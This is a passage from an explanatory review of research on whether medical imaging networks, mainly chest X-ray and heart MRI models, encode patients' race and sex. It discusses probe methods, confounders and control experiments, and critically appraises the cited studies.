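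The hospital's records describe patients much more crudely than an X-ray does. BMI is a single number, and two people with the same BMI can carry their fat and muscle in different places. The disease labels record only whether a report mentioned a condition, not how severe it was or what it looked like. The AUROC of 0.65 from age, sex, disease and build together therefore estimates how well those records predict race, and the same characteristics could reveal more in an image.

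The other problem is that weak clues add up. Consider a feature that follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, but whose average differs between them by *d* standard deviations. If a classifier makes the best use of *n* such features, and they vary independently within each group, its AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(d√n / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.61 from a single feature corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4. Ten features of that strength give 0.81, 25 give 0.92, and 54 give 0.98. Real features overlap, so a network would need more of them, but a chest X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels and many bones, organs and layers of tissue. The calculation shows only that many weak clues could explain the result, not that they do.

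Heart ultrasound is an example of weak clues adding up. Duffy and colleagues trained networks at Cedars-Sinai on four standard views of the heart. From any single view, the networks identified White patients with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.63 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. Combining the four views raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.72.

The same study reported that a list of patients' other illnesses, with no image, separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, slightly better than the 0.59 that a network trained on the most informative single view achieved for White patients. The records showed chronic kidney disease in 41% of cases for Black patients and 25% for White patients, and high blood pressure in 71% and 60%. Both conditions can change the heart, so differences in health could explain much of the ultrasound networks' modest success, though nobody has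 shown that the networks use these differences.

Sex explains little of the ultrasound result. Before Duffy and colleagues introduced any imbalance of their own, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. Training on equal numbers of men and women lowered the AUROC for White patients by only 0.02.

Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, ran a similar test on chest X-rays, but they changed the test data instead of the training data. They trained a network on CheXpert to separate White from non-White patients and tested it on a series of samples from MIMIC-CXR. The samples ranged from one where all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women to one where this was reversed. The AUROC fell from about 0.93 in the first sample to 0.87 in the last. When they used age instead of sex, splitting the patients at 40, it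 fell from about 0.93 to 0.85.

Bachina and colleagues conclude that networks may predict race "primarily" by detecting other characteristics, but their results support a smaller role for age and sex. A network that mainly used sex to predict race would do worse than guessing once the researchers reversed the relationship between the two, but their network still ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. Its predictions must depend mostly on something else, which could include characteristics that the researchers did not vary.

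### Machines and hospital routines

Some of the clues may come from the hospital rather than the patient. Two X-rays of the same person can look different if radiographers use a different machine, voltage or patient position, or if the software adjusts the contrast differently. If any of these differences correlate with race, a network could use them to predict it.

According to Sutariya and Petersen, William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) shows that technical factors such as the view contribute greatly to a network's ability to detect race. Radiographers usually X-ray patients from back to front if they can stand, and from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, if they are too ill to get up. The view therefore carries information about how ill the patient was and which part of the hospital they were in, both of which may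 differ between racial groups.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked how much a classifier could learn from the shades of grey alone. They collected 298,827 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three other US health systems. They reduced each X-ray to 255 percentages, one for the share of pixels at each shade except pure black. These percentages contain no information about shapes or locations.

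They report that the best classifier separated Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77, but that figure may be an error. Their table gives this classifier an AUROC of 77.2% and an accuracy of 68.5%, while a neural network tested on the same data has nearly the reverse, 68.4% and 77.0%. Only about a quarter of the X-rays came from Black patients, so answering "not Black" every time would be about 75% accurate, which is better than the 68.5% listed for the classifier. If the table swapped this classifier's two numbers, its true AUROC is about 0.69. The best AUROC within a single health system was 0.74, for Black against White patients in Minnesota, and the best for MIMIC-CXR alone was only about 0.6.

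The shades of grey in an X-ray clearly carry some information about a patient's race, though far less than the whole image. Black patients had more pixels in a range of dark greys that often correspond to skin, muscle, parts of the lungs or the background. Burns and colleagues say the classifiers may be detecting obesity. But the number of pixels of each shade depends on both the X-ray's exposure and the amount of soft tissue in it, so the counts don't separate the hospital's effect from the patient's.

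*An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* found that hand-crafted features, measurements that a program calculates from breast MRI scans with fixed formulas, also contain information about race. So a classifier can detect race without features learned by a deep network.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether differences between machines explain the success of networks trained on whole images. They used only Emory X-rays taken on one model of machine, the Carestream DRX-Revolution, at a constant voltage and exposure. The AUROC for separating Black from White patients was 0.99, the same as without those restrictions. The machine is a mobile bedside unit, so the view probably varied little too. Gichoya and colleagues also found that networks still predicted race well when trained on images from only one type of equipment or one hospital location.

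This doesn't contradict Lotter's finding. A network may use the view or the machine settings when they differ between groups, and predict race just as well from other clues when they don't, as networks did when researchers removed one band of wave patterns or one square of the image. Even with the machine, voltage and exposure fixed, how staff position the patient and how the software processes the image can still vary. One kind of contrast adjustment seems to matter little, since Sutariya and Petersen's probes predicted race as well as before when they evened out the contrast in small tiles across each X-ray.

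More recently, *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to try to identify the clues. Its system compares two sets of X-rays and describes in words how they differ. It proposes differences based on small samples from each set, then scores each proposal against all the images. To study race, the researchers trained a network on 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then gave the system two sets of X-rays that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence, one as White and the other as Asian.

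The system associated White patients with medical devices, such as ports for delivering drugs into a vein, and with abnormalities such as a large hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. For Asian patients, seven of its top ten differences were normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction in medical imaging is largely due to non-biological confounders.

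Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The system describes how two groups of images differ, but not which of those differences the network used. The researchers did not match the patients by age, and older patients tend to have more devices and more disease whatever their race. A hernia is also a feature of the patient's body, not of hospital practice. Because the system uses radiologists' vocabulary to describe differences, it would probably miss a subtle change in texture that they have no word for. In the researchers' own test on 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, the system's first answer was right 47% of the time.

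### Heart scans and the tissue around the heart

The clearest evidence about which parts of an image reveal race comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) used scans of 218 Black and 218 White participants in UK Biobank. They matched each Black participant with a White participant of the same sex and nearly the same age, and every scan came from one scanner in Cheadle, England. This removes many of the group differences that complicate the chest X-ray studies.

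A network that classified single images by race was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers gave it only the outlines that experts had drawn around the heart's chambers and muscle, its accuracy fell to 74.2%. The shape of the heart therefore carries some information about race, but the full image contains much more.

They next cropped each image to a box around the heart, and the network's accuracy fell to 55.4%. When they instead blurred only the heart, accuracy was still 91.3%. Almost all the information the network used must therefore lie outside the heart. Heat maps also showed that the strongest influence came from the heart in only 6% of the test images, compared with 42% for other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and 50% for image artefacts. These artefacts are false patterns that arise when the scanner's magnetic field interacts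 with the body. In one common type, skin and fat appear as faint echoes at regular intervals across the picture.

Body fat may explain this, because the Black participants had a slightly higher average BMI, 28.6 against 26.9. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with participants matched for both age and BMI, and report that accuracy fell to 55.4%. If that is right, matching for BMI removed nearly all the network's ability to identify race.

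There are reasons to doubt it. The figure is identical to the one for cropped images, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. It is also hard to reconcile with the difference in BMI, because the two groups' averages were only about a third of a standard deviation apart. If BMI follows a bell curve in each group, a classifier using only participants' exact BMI would identify race correctly about 57% of the time, so BMI alone cannot have produced 96% accuracy. The distribution of fat, which BMI does not capture, could have contributed more. Matching may also have left too few participants to train the network well.

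The network's accuracy may also partly reflect when the scans were taken. By chance, the White participants in the sample were scanned in earlier years on average. If small changes in scanning procedure altered the artefacts over time, the network could have linked them to race through the scan date. In a separate experiment on outlining the heart, Lee and colleagues matched participants by scan year and found that this made no difference to the performance gap between the groups. They don't report the same check for the network that classified race.

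The study was mainly about *segmentation*, which here means outlining the heart in an image. Doctors use the outlines to calculate how much blood the heart pumps. Earlier work had found that segmentation networks draw them less accurately for groups that are scarce in the training data. Training on images cropped around the heart narrowed the accuracy gap between Black and White participants but did not close it. The researchers think some of the remaining gap may come from differences in the heart itself. They also point out that hearts vary in size but the crops had to be the same size, so many crops still included some surrounding tissue.

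Five segmentation networks were trained on groups that ranged from entirely Black to entirely White. A probe trained on the representation from the first half of each network, reduced to its main dimensions, predicted participants' race with 94.9% to 95.1% accuracy. The network trained only on White participants could not have learned from its training data what distinguishes them from Black participants, yet its representation separated the two groups just as well.

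## Can sex and race be read from networks trained only to detect disease?

Yes, chest X-ray networks trained only to detect disease encode race, and so do networks trained only to outline the heart in MRI scans. In one test, a probe predicted race from a disease-trained network's representation with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the racial group. Networks trained to predict race scored higher on the same X-rays, at 0.93 to 0.98. Sex is probably easier to read than race.

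### How to train a probe

Researchers first train a network to detect disease using X-rays and diagnoses, without giving it any patient's sex or race. They then replace its final layer with a new one that has an output for each racial group, and freeze the other layers. They train the new layer on the same X-rays, now labelled with the patients' recorded races. Finally, they measure how well it predicts race in patients who were not in the training data.

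The new layer is the probe. Like the layer it replaces, it takes a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the representation, plus a constant, as the score for each group. A patient can have several diseases but has only one recorded race in these datasets, so the probabilities for the groups must add up to 1. A formula called the softmax ensures that they do. With three groups, the probability of group k is

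p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3)),

where s_k is the score for group k. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The penalty in training is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the patient's recorded group.

A three-way race probe has 3,075 trainable numbers (3 × 1,024 weights and 3 constants). The backbone's weights, about 7 million, are frozen. If they were trained too, the network would learn to predict race from the image, and the test would measure what the X-ray contains instead of what the disease detector had extracted from it.

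The probe is simple for a similar reason. A large classifier might predict race through complicated calculations that the disease detector never makes. A probe of the same form as the discarded layer can pick up only information that the discarded layer could also have used. However, if race is present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, a simple probe will miss it and its AUROC will be too low.

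A single layer on a frozen backbone can also detect disease. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers this way, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine public networks, including a DenseNet-121.

Probes must be tested on new patients because even a simple probe can memorise the patients it was trained on. A probe that sorts patients into two groups has 1,025 adjustable numbers, enough to split up to about 2,050 patients in almost any way, including at random. A perfect score on a training set of that size would therefore not be evidence that the network encodes sex or race. Researchers also penalise large weights to discourage memorising.

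Hospitals often X-ray the same person many times, so a probe should be tested on patients whose images it wasn't trained on. Askari and Golnari (2026) do this for general-purpose models in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They average all of a patient's representations into one and score each patient with a probe trained only on other patients.

### Race in a chest X-ray detector

In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 to detect the 14 labels in MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and trained a race probe on its representation. They did the same with a second DenseNet-121 trained to recognise individual patients, using 1,509 people with at least 20 frontal X-rays each. The table compares the two probes' AUROCs with others from their preprint, all for MIMIC-CXR.

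| Race predicted from | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 disease labels, without the image | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Representation of the disease detector | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Representation of the patient-recognition network | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| The image, by a DenseNet-121 trained on race | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The image, by a ResNet-34 trained on race | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

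The disease detector is best compared with the DenseNet-121 trained on race, because the two have the same design. The probe's average AUROC is 0.83, about three-quarters of the way from guessing (0.5) to the race-trained network's 0.94. The race-trained network used smaller images, 224 pixels across instead of 320, but that probably matters little, because going from 240 to 320 pixels in the preprint's tests changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.01.

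An AUROC of 0.86 is too low to identify individual patients reliably. At a typical threshold, a probe with that AUROC would flag about 78% of Black patients and wrongly flag about 22% of everyone else. Black patients make up about 17% of MIMIC-CXR, so among 1,000 patients it would flag about 132 of the 170 Black patients and 184 of the other 830.

A disease detector inevitably encodes some information about race, because its representation has to reflect disease and some diseases are more common in some racial groups. But the disease labels alone predict race with an AUROC of at most 0.61, so the representation must contain information about race beyond those labels. Some of this extra information could still be medical, such as the severity and location of disease.

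Both probes may have been tested on patients who were also in the training data. In the preprint's supplement, the researchers describe a random split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but don't say whether they kept each patient's X-rays together. MIMIC-CXR has nearly six X-rays per patient, so if they split the data by image, most of the test patients were also in the training data.

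That probably made little difference for the disease detector. A probe with only 3,075 adjustable numbers cannot memorise the race of tens of thousands of patients, so it has to rely on features that many patients share.

The patient-recognition result is less secure. A network can learn to recognise people only if it is trained on their X-rays, so the test X-rays almost certainly came from the same 1,509 patients, few enough for a probe to memorise. If the network gave all the X-rays of one patient nearly the same representation, the probe could have learned each patient's race separately, even if the representation contained no general sign of race. The figure of 0.90 for Asian patients also depends on only about 50 people, if Asian patients were as common among the 1,509 as in the whole dataset.

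The result for the disease detector comes from a single hospital. Networks trained to predict race did nearly as well at new hospitals, but the race information in a disease detector may not carry over as well. Sutariya and Petersen also trained networks to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, and their race probe had an AUROC of only 0.62 on CheXpert. The two studies differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the change of hospital.

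The experiment does not appear in the main text of the study's final version, the 2022 journal article by Gichoya and colleagues, or in its summary table, which does list other experiments whose results are only in the appendix. The researchers had said in the preprint's abstract that the findings held for models "optimized to perform clinically motivated tasks". They dropped that claim from the journal abstract and don't explain the change in the main text. The figures of 0.80 to 0.86 therefore come from the preprint, though the omission is not evidence that the result was wrong.

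Banerjee and colleagues also concluded from the experiment that networks will probably pick up signs of race by accident and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". But they didn't test whether the network used these cues in its diagnoses. They had discarded its final layer, which might have given the race-related features a lot of weight or almost none.

The journal article similarly claims, but without the experiment, that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. It bases this claim on earlier research that found gaps between subgroups, but such gaps can arise even when a model does not rely on race.

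### Chests, eyes and skin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested a wider range of disease detectors as part of a study of subgroup gaps. They mostly trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each of four labels in MIMIC-CXR, whereas Banerjee and colleagues had trained one network on all 14 chest X-ray labels. The four labels were "no finding", effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Yang and colleagues also trained networks to detect retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in a collection of 6,800 eye images, and to recognise "no finding" in a collection of 32,259 skin images.

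They froze each network and trained probes to predict age group, sex, race, and the combination of sex and race. For the eye and skin images, the probes predicted only age group and sex. They tried several strengths of the penalty for large weights and kept the one that worked best on a validation set. They then calculated an AUROC for each group against the rest and took the unweighted average, so Asian patients, who account for 3% of the MIMIC-CXR images in this study, affect it as much as White patients, who account for 61%.

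Yang and colleagues found that all four kinds of chest X-ray network encoded all four attributes "to a high degree", and that the eye and skin networks also encoded age and sex. Each AUROC is an average over three training runs, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. The article charts the AUROCs but doesn't print their values, so it is better evidence that encoding is widespread than of how strong it is.

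The researchers also trained networks on all 14 chest X-ray labels at once and got a similar result. A network can therefore encode sex and race even when it is trained to recognise only one condition, at least if it starts from weights learned on everyday photographs. Banerjee and colleagues also started from such weights, so neither study can show whether the information came from the disease training.

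Patients' group labels influenced which networks Yang and colleagues studied. The researchers decided when to stop training, and which settings to keep, by looking at the AUROC for disease in the worst-served group. But they didn't adjust any weights in the ordinary disease detectors to fit those labels, so this selection is unlikely to explain the encoding.

The two studies aren't fully independent. Three of the five people who wrote the 2024 article, Haoran Zhang, Judy Gichoya and Marzyeh Ghassemi, also worked on the earlier study, and both teams measured encoding in chest X-ray networks trained on MIMIC-CXR.

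### How much the diagnosis alone gives away

A network trained on one label has to encode that label, which may itself be a clue to the patient's age, sex or race. The size of that clue is easy to calculate. Suppose that a fraction *p* of one group has the label and a fraction *q* of another group does. If a classifier knows only whether each patient has the label, its AUROC for telling the groups apart is

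AUROC = ½ + |p − q| / 2.

An early version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), lists how common each label is in each group. In MIMIC-CXR, 64.0% of X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 23.3% for patients over 80. That label alone would therefore separate the two age groups with an AUROC of 0.70. The table gives AUROCs calculated the same way for all four labels.

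| Label known | Youngest or oldest group | Female or male | Black or White |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Effusion | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A perfect detector of "no finding" would encode age to some extent even if its representation contained only the answer, because how common that label is varies with age. All four labels are about as common in women as in men, so a probe that reads sex well from a cardiomegaly detector must be using something other than whether the patient has cardiomegaly. Race is closer to sex than to age in this respect.

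These values depend on the hospital. In CheXpert, "no finding" is much rarer, at 20.5% in the youngest group and 3.7% in the oldest, so it would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.58. But cardiomegaly is a slightly better clue to race in CheXpert. It appears on 19.6% of Black patients' X-rays and 11.5% of White patients', which gives an AUROC of 0.54 instead of 0.51.

Disease could reveal more about patients than the table shows, because a real representation reflects more than whether a disease is present. An enlarged heart, for example, may look different in a man of 30 and a woman of 85.

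### Which attribute is easiest to read?

Sex is probably easier than race to read from chest X-rays. Breast tissue casts a large shadow, and networks trained to predict sex are almost always right. A study by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that sex also remains easier to read after networks are trained on disease. According to Gichoya and colleagues, Jabbour's team tuned only the final layers of networks already trained on diagnoses. The AUROC was 0.96 for sex and 0.66 for race.

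That test tuned several layers, which gives a network more freedom than replacing one, so it was not a pure probe. The figure for race is also less reliable because there were too few Black patients. Still, 0.66 is far below 0.96, and the 0.80 to 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues found for race with far more patients is also below 0.96.

Comparisons with age are harder because researchers have to divide it into bands. Patients aged 59 and 61 may look the same on an X-ray but fall into different bands. The middle bands are the hardest to predict because they have neighbours on both sides. When Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict age directly from skin images, it did better on patients aged 18 to 40 and 60 to 80 than on those aged 40 to 60. A low average AUROC for age may therefore partly reflect where the researchers drew the boundaries.

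In the same experiment, age was harder to predict than sex from skin images, even for networks trained directly on those attributes. If a probe on a skin disease detector reads age poorly, this may be because the images contain little information about age, not because the detector discarded it.

Predicting sex and race together adds limited evidence beyond predicting each alone, because a representation that encodes the two separately would be expected to do well on the combination too. A probe that can score patients for "female" and for "Black" can add the two scores, and the sum will tend to rank Black women above everyone else.

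## Does disease training put that information there?

Disease training mostly does not put that information there, at least in chest X-ray networks that start from weights learned on everyday photographs. A probe can predict race from such a network almost as well before disease training as after it. Glocker and colleagues found this while checking a conclusion Banerjee and colleagues drew from their own probe. Their argument starts with an example of points that differ in colour and shape.

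### Four coloured shapes

Suppose a network sorts points by colour and represents each one as two numbers, x₁ and x₂. A point is blue if x₁ + x₂ is positive and orange if it is negative. Its shape is a cross if x₁ − x₂ is positive and a circle if it is negative.

| Point (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | Colour | x₁ − x₂ | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | blue | 1 | cross |
| (1, 2) | 3 | blue | −1 | circle |
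| (−1, −2) | −3 | orange | 1 | cross |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | orange | −1 | circle |

The network's final layer gives x₁ and x₂ a weight of 1 each. The total is 3 for both blue points and −3 for both orange ones, so the network gets every colour right. A probe trained to predict shape from the frozen representation only has to give x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1 to get every shape right too, with an AUROC of 1.0.

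Yet each colour has one cross and one circle, so knowing a point's shape doesn't help predict its colour. Shape doesn't affect the network's answer either, because (2, 1) and (1, 2) have different shapes but the same total. If colour stands for disease and shape for race, a probe can recover race perfectly from this network even though race makes no difference to its diagnoses.

The result would be different if colour depended only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour could then discard x₂, and no probe could recover the shape from what was left. The result would also be different if every blue point were a cross and every orange point a circle. Any classifier for colour would then also classify shape, and nobody could tell which of the two the network had learned.

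A probe for shape would score 1.0 in this last case, as it does in the table, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the network depends on shape. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to "a diagnostic test that has 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". It flags every network that uses race, along with an unknown number that don't.

Hospital data fall in between, because race and disease are weakly correlated. In CheXpert, 33% of Black patients' X-rays have the effusion label, compared with 41% of White patients'. Researchers can test whether a disease detector learns race because of this correlation by running the same probe on networks that could not have learned the correlation.

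### Networks with no chance to learn race

Glocker and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 to detect the 14 labels in 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, froze the backbone and trained a race probe on it. They tested the probe on 38,240 X-rays of other patients. They then did the same with three more backbones: one they trained to detect disease using only White patients' X-rays, one trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled everyday photographs), and an untrained one with random weights.

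For the sex test, they used a network trained only on men in place of the White-only one. White patients and men are the largest race and sex groups in CheXpert, so leaving out everyone else removed the least data. The White-only network still had 59,238 X-rays to learn from.

The table gives the AUROCs. The researchers measured sex prediction separately within each racial group, so the last column shows a range.

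| Backbone's training | White | Asian | Black | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Disease, White patients only (for sex, men only) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.91–0.93 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Race or sex itself | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The White-only network could not have learned differences between racial groups during training, such as effusion being less common in Black patients' X-rays. Yet a probe predicts race from it as well as from the network trained on everyone. Likewise, a probe can predict sex from a network whose disease training included no women. These scores therefore don't show that a network has learned a link between race or sex and disease. Lee and colleagues got a similar result for heart MRI, where a network trained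 to outline the hearts of White participants separated Black from White participants as well as any other network did.

Learning to detect disease in White patients might still produce features that differ between racial groups, such as some measure of body build. The photograph network shows that features can correlate with race without disease training. It had never processed a medical image, but its layers respond to edges and textures, which X-rays also have, and some weighted sum of those responses correlates with race.

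The random network is untrained. Its layers scramble every image in the same way, so differences between X-rays remain in its output. Glocker and colleagues describe a probe on this network as similar to a simple classifier, and use it to gauge how hard the task is. The probe's average AUROC for race is 0.71, against 0.79 for the disease detector. Guessing would score 0.5, so the random network gets about 70% of the disease detector's advantage over guessing.

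### Before and after disease training

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an early version of the study, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) report that their disease detectors started from the ImageNet weights. The photograph network is therefore the disease detector before it was trained on X-rays, so comparing the two shows what disease training changed.

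The early version also has results for MIMIC-CXR and for a second design, ResNet-34. The next table averages each set of AUROCs over the three racial groups.

| | Random weights | Photographs only | Photographs, then disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Race, DenseNet-121, MIMIC-CXR | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Race, ResNet-34, CheXpert | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
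| Sex, DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Sex, DenseNet-121, MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Sex, ResNet-34, CheXpert | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Disease training changed these averages by about 0.02 at most, but some of the underlying changes were larger, and they went in both directions. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC for race rose by 0.03 for White and Black patients and fell by 0.02 for Asian patients. In ResNet-34, the AUROC for sex among Asian patients fell from 0.89 to 0.85, so disease training can also make an attribute harder to read.

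On the same X-rays, the random ResNet-34 backbone did much worse than the random DenseNet-121 backbone. How much information survives an untrained network evidently depends on the network's design, so 0.71 is not a fixed property of chest X-rays.

Most of the race information that Banerjee and colleagues found earlier in a disease detector would probably have been there without the disease training. Their detector had also started as a network trained on photographs, and their probe used it to predict race in MIMIC-CXR with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. In the same dataset, Glocker and colleagues got 0.77 to 0.81 from a disease detector and 0.77 to 0.79 from the network trained only on photographs.

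Similar AUROCs don't prove that the two representations contain the same information about race. Disease training might have destroyed some of the old clues to race and created new ones that are about as good. A probe trained on both representations together could test this, because it should beat a probe trained on either one alone if they contain different clues.

Glocker and colleagues also don't report results for a control, a disease detector trained from random weights. If its race AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79, that would show that disease training can produce the information about race that training on photographs otherwise supplies. Their experiment shows that a network can encode race without disease training, but it doesn't show that disease training never contributes.

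The controls undermine the argument that a network must have learned race because it was useful, but they don't show whether the network uses race, or that its presence is harmless. If a probe can detect race in a network before disease training begins, the final layer can use that information from the first batch of X-rays, and will tend to do so if it helps predict the labels.

### One network for disease, sex and race

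Glocker and colleagues next trained a DenseNet-121 to predict disease, sex and race together. The model had one shared backbone and a separate final layer for each task, so errors on any task adjusted the backbone's weights. They reasoned that if race or sex were closely tied to disease, learning to predict one should help the model predict the others.

Disease detection hardly changed. On CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.86 for both "no finding" and effusion, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary detector. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROCs stayed at 0.85 and 0.90. Glocker and colleagues suggest that race and sex may therefore not be informative about disease in these data.

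But this test could hardly have detected a shortcut based on race, because race is such a weak clue. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients account for 12% of the X-rays with the effusion label and 21% of those without it. Knowing only whether a patient is Black would therefore predict effusion with an AUROC of 0.54. In the bell-curve formula for combining clues, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16, while the network's own 0.90 corresponds to 1.81. If the two clues are independent, their squares add:

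√(1.81² + 0.16²) ≈ 1.82,

which gives an AUROC of about 0.901. A network that made the best possible use of race would improve by only 0.001, far too little to notice.

Error rates are more sensitive, and some of them did change. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of all X-rays without an effusion, the two networks gave these results on MIMIC-CXR:

| | Disease only | Disease, sex and race |
|---|---|---|
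| Effusions caught, White patients | 84% | 86% |
| Effusions caught, Black patients | 79% | 74% |
| Wrongly flagged, White patients | 22% | 23% |
| Wrongly flagged, Black patients | 15% | 11% |

The joint network flagged Black patients less often whether or not they had an effusion. Effusion is less common among Black patients in this dataset, so we would expect this result if the network used race to predict effusion. The AUROC within each group stayed the same, so the network distinguished Black patients with an effusion from those without one as accurately as before, but it gave Black patients lower scores relative to everyone else.

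Chance is another possible explanation. When Glocker and colleagues trained their ordinary MIMIC-CXR detector three times, its results typically varied by less than half a percentage point, so a five-point fall is large by comparison. But they don't report repeat runs of the joint network, and on CheXpert the share of Black patients' effusions it caught fell by only two points. After joint training on CheXpert, DenseNet-121 also gave women more false "no finding" results, while ResNet-34 gave them fewer.

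Glocker and colleagues raise another objection to their own test, that an ordinary disease detector might already contain so much information about race and sex that training it to predict them adds nothing. They argue that a probe on the ordinary detector should then do nearly as well as the joint network, but the joint network's average AUROC was higher by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex.

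This is better evidence than the unchanged disease scores. An X-ray contains enough information to predict race with an AUROC of 0.96, and the backbone can extract it, since the joint network did. Yet the AUROC for predicting race was 0.78 before disease training and 0.79 after it. If race had been a valuable shortcut, training would probably have made it easier to predict, and there is little sign that it did. A network could still make slight use of the rough signal it started with.

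### The main directions of variation

Glocker and colleagues looked for such use by examining the representations directly. Each representation is a list of 1,024 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. That is too many to plot, but *principal component analysis* can reduce the space to a few directions. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on.

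For the four coloured shapes, the first component is the diagonal along which x₁ + x₂ changes, and it accounts for 90% of the variance, the usual measure of spread. The second is the diagonal along which x₁ − x₂ changes, and it accounts for the other 10%. Along the first component, blue and orange are far apart, while the crosses and circles lie in exactly the same places. Glocker and colleagues looked for the same pattern in X-rays, with disease in place of colour and race or sex in place of shape.

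They resampled the test set so that the racial groups matched in age and disease, then plotted the first four components for 3,000 test X-rays, 1,000 from each group. In the ordinary disease detector, the first component separated X-rays labelled "no finding" from those labelled effusion. They saw no obvious pattern for sex or race, but younger patients clustered with "no finding", which makes sense because they are healthier.

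In the joint network, sex dominated the first component, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. Training on sex and race had made them major sources of variation, which they were not in the ordinary detector. Glocker and colleagues also suggest that disease, sex and race may be largely unrelated in the network's predictions, like colour and shape in the example, because the components are at right angles. Principal components are always at right angles, so this is weak evidence by itself.

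It is better to check whether the groups differ along the component that separates disease, or in the final disease scores. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each group that falls below every possible cut-off and takes the largest difference. For example, if the difference is largest at a cut-off where 60% of one group and 45% of the other fall below, the result is 0.15.

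The test then gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the two groups really had the same distribution. Researchers conventionally count a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. Glocker and colleagues adjusted their p-values upwards because they ran many tests, and some would otherwise have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The table shows the adjusted p-values for CheXpert.

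| | White and Asian | Asian and Black | Black and White | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary disease detector** | | | | |
| Disease component | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| "No finding" score | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Effusion score | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| **Joint network** | | | | |
| Disease component | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| "No finding" score | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.0009 |
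| Effusion score | 0.75 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Along the disease component, only one of the eight comparisons has a p-value below 0.05. The final scores are less reassuring, because the ordinary detector gave Black patients different effusion scores from both White and Asian patients, and gave Asian patients different "no finding" scores from both other groups. The ordinary detector showed no such difference between men and women, but the joint network did for both labels. Making sex prominent in the representation may therefore have allowed it to affect the disease scores.

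With thousands of X-rays, a shift too small to matter to any patient can produce a very low p-value. But the shift in the effusion scores was big enough to see in the plots, and Glocker and colleagues connect it with the network flagging Black patients at lower rates.

The shift also has several possible causes. The network might use race, effusions might tend to be smaller in one group's X-rays, or the labels might be less accurate for that group. Matching the groups by age and disease prevalence would not remove the last two differences.

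The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease detectors use race, directly or indirectly. But they warn that people looking at plots can miss weak relationships, and they acknowledge that the tests suggest some association between patients' characteristics and the disease predictions. They add that the tests can't establish unequal performance without a comparison of the groups' results.

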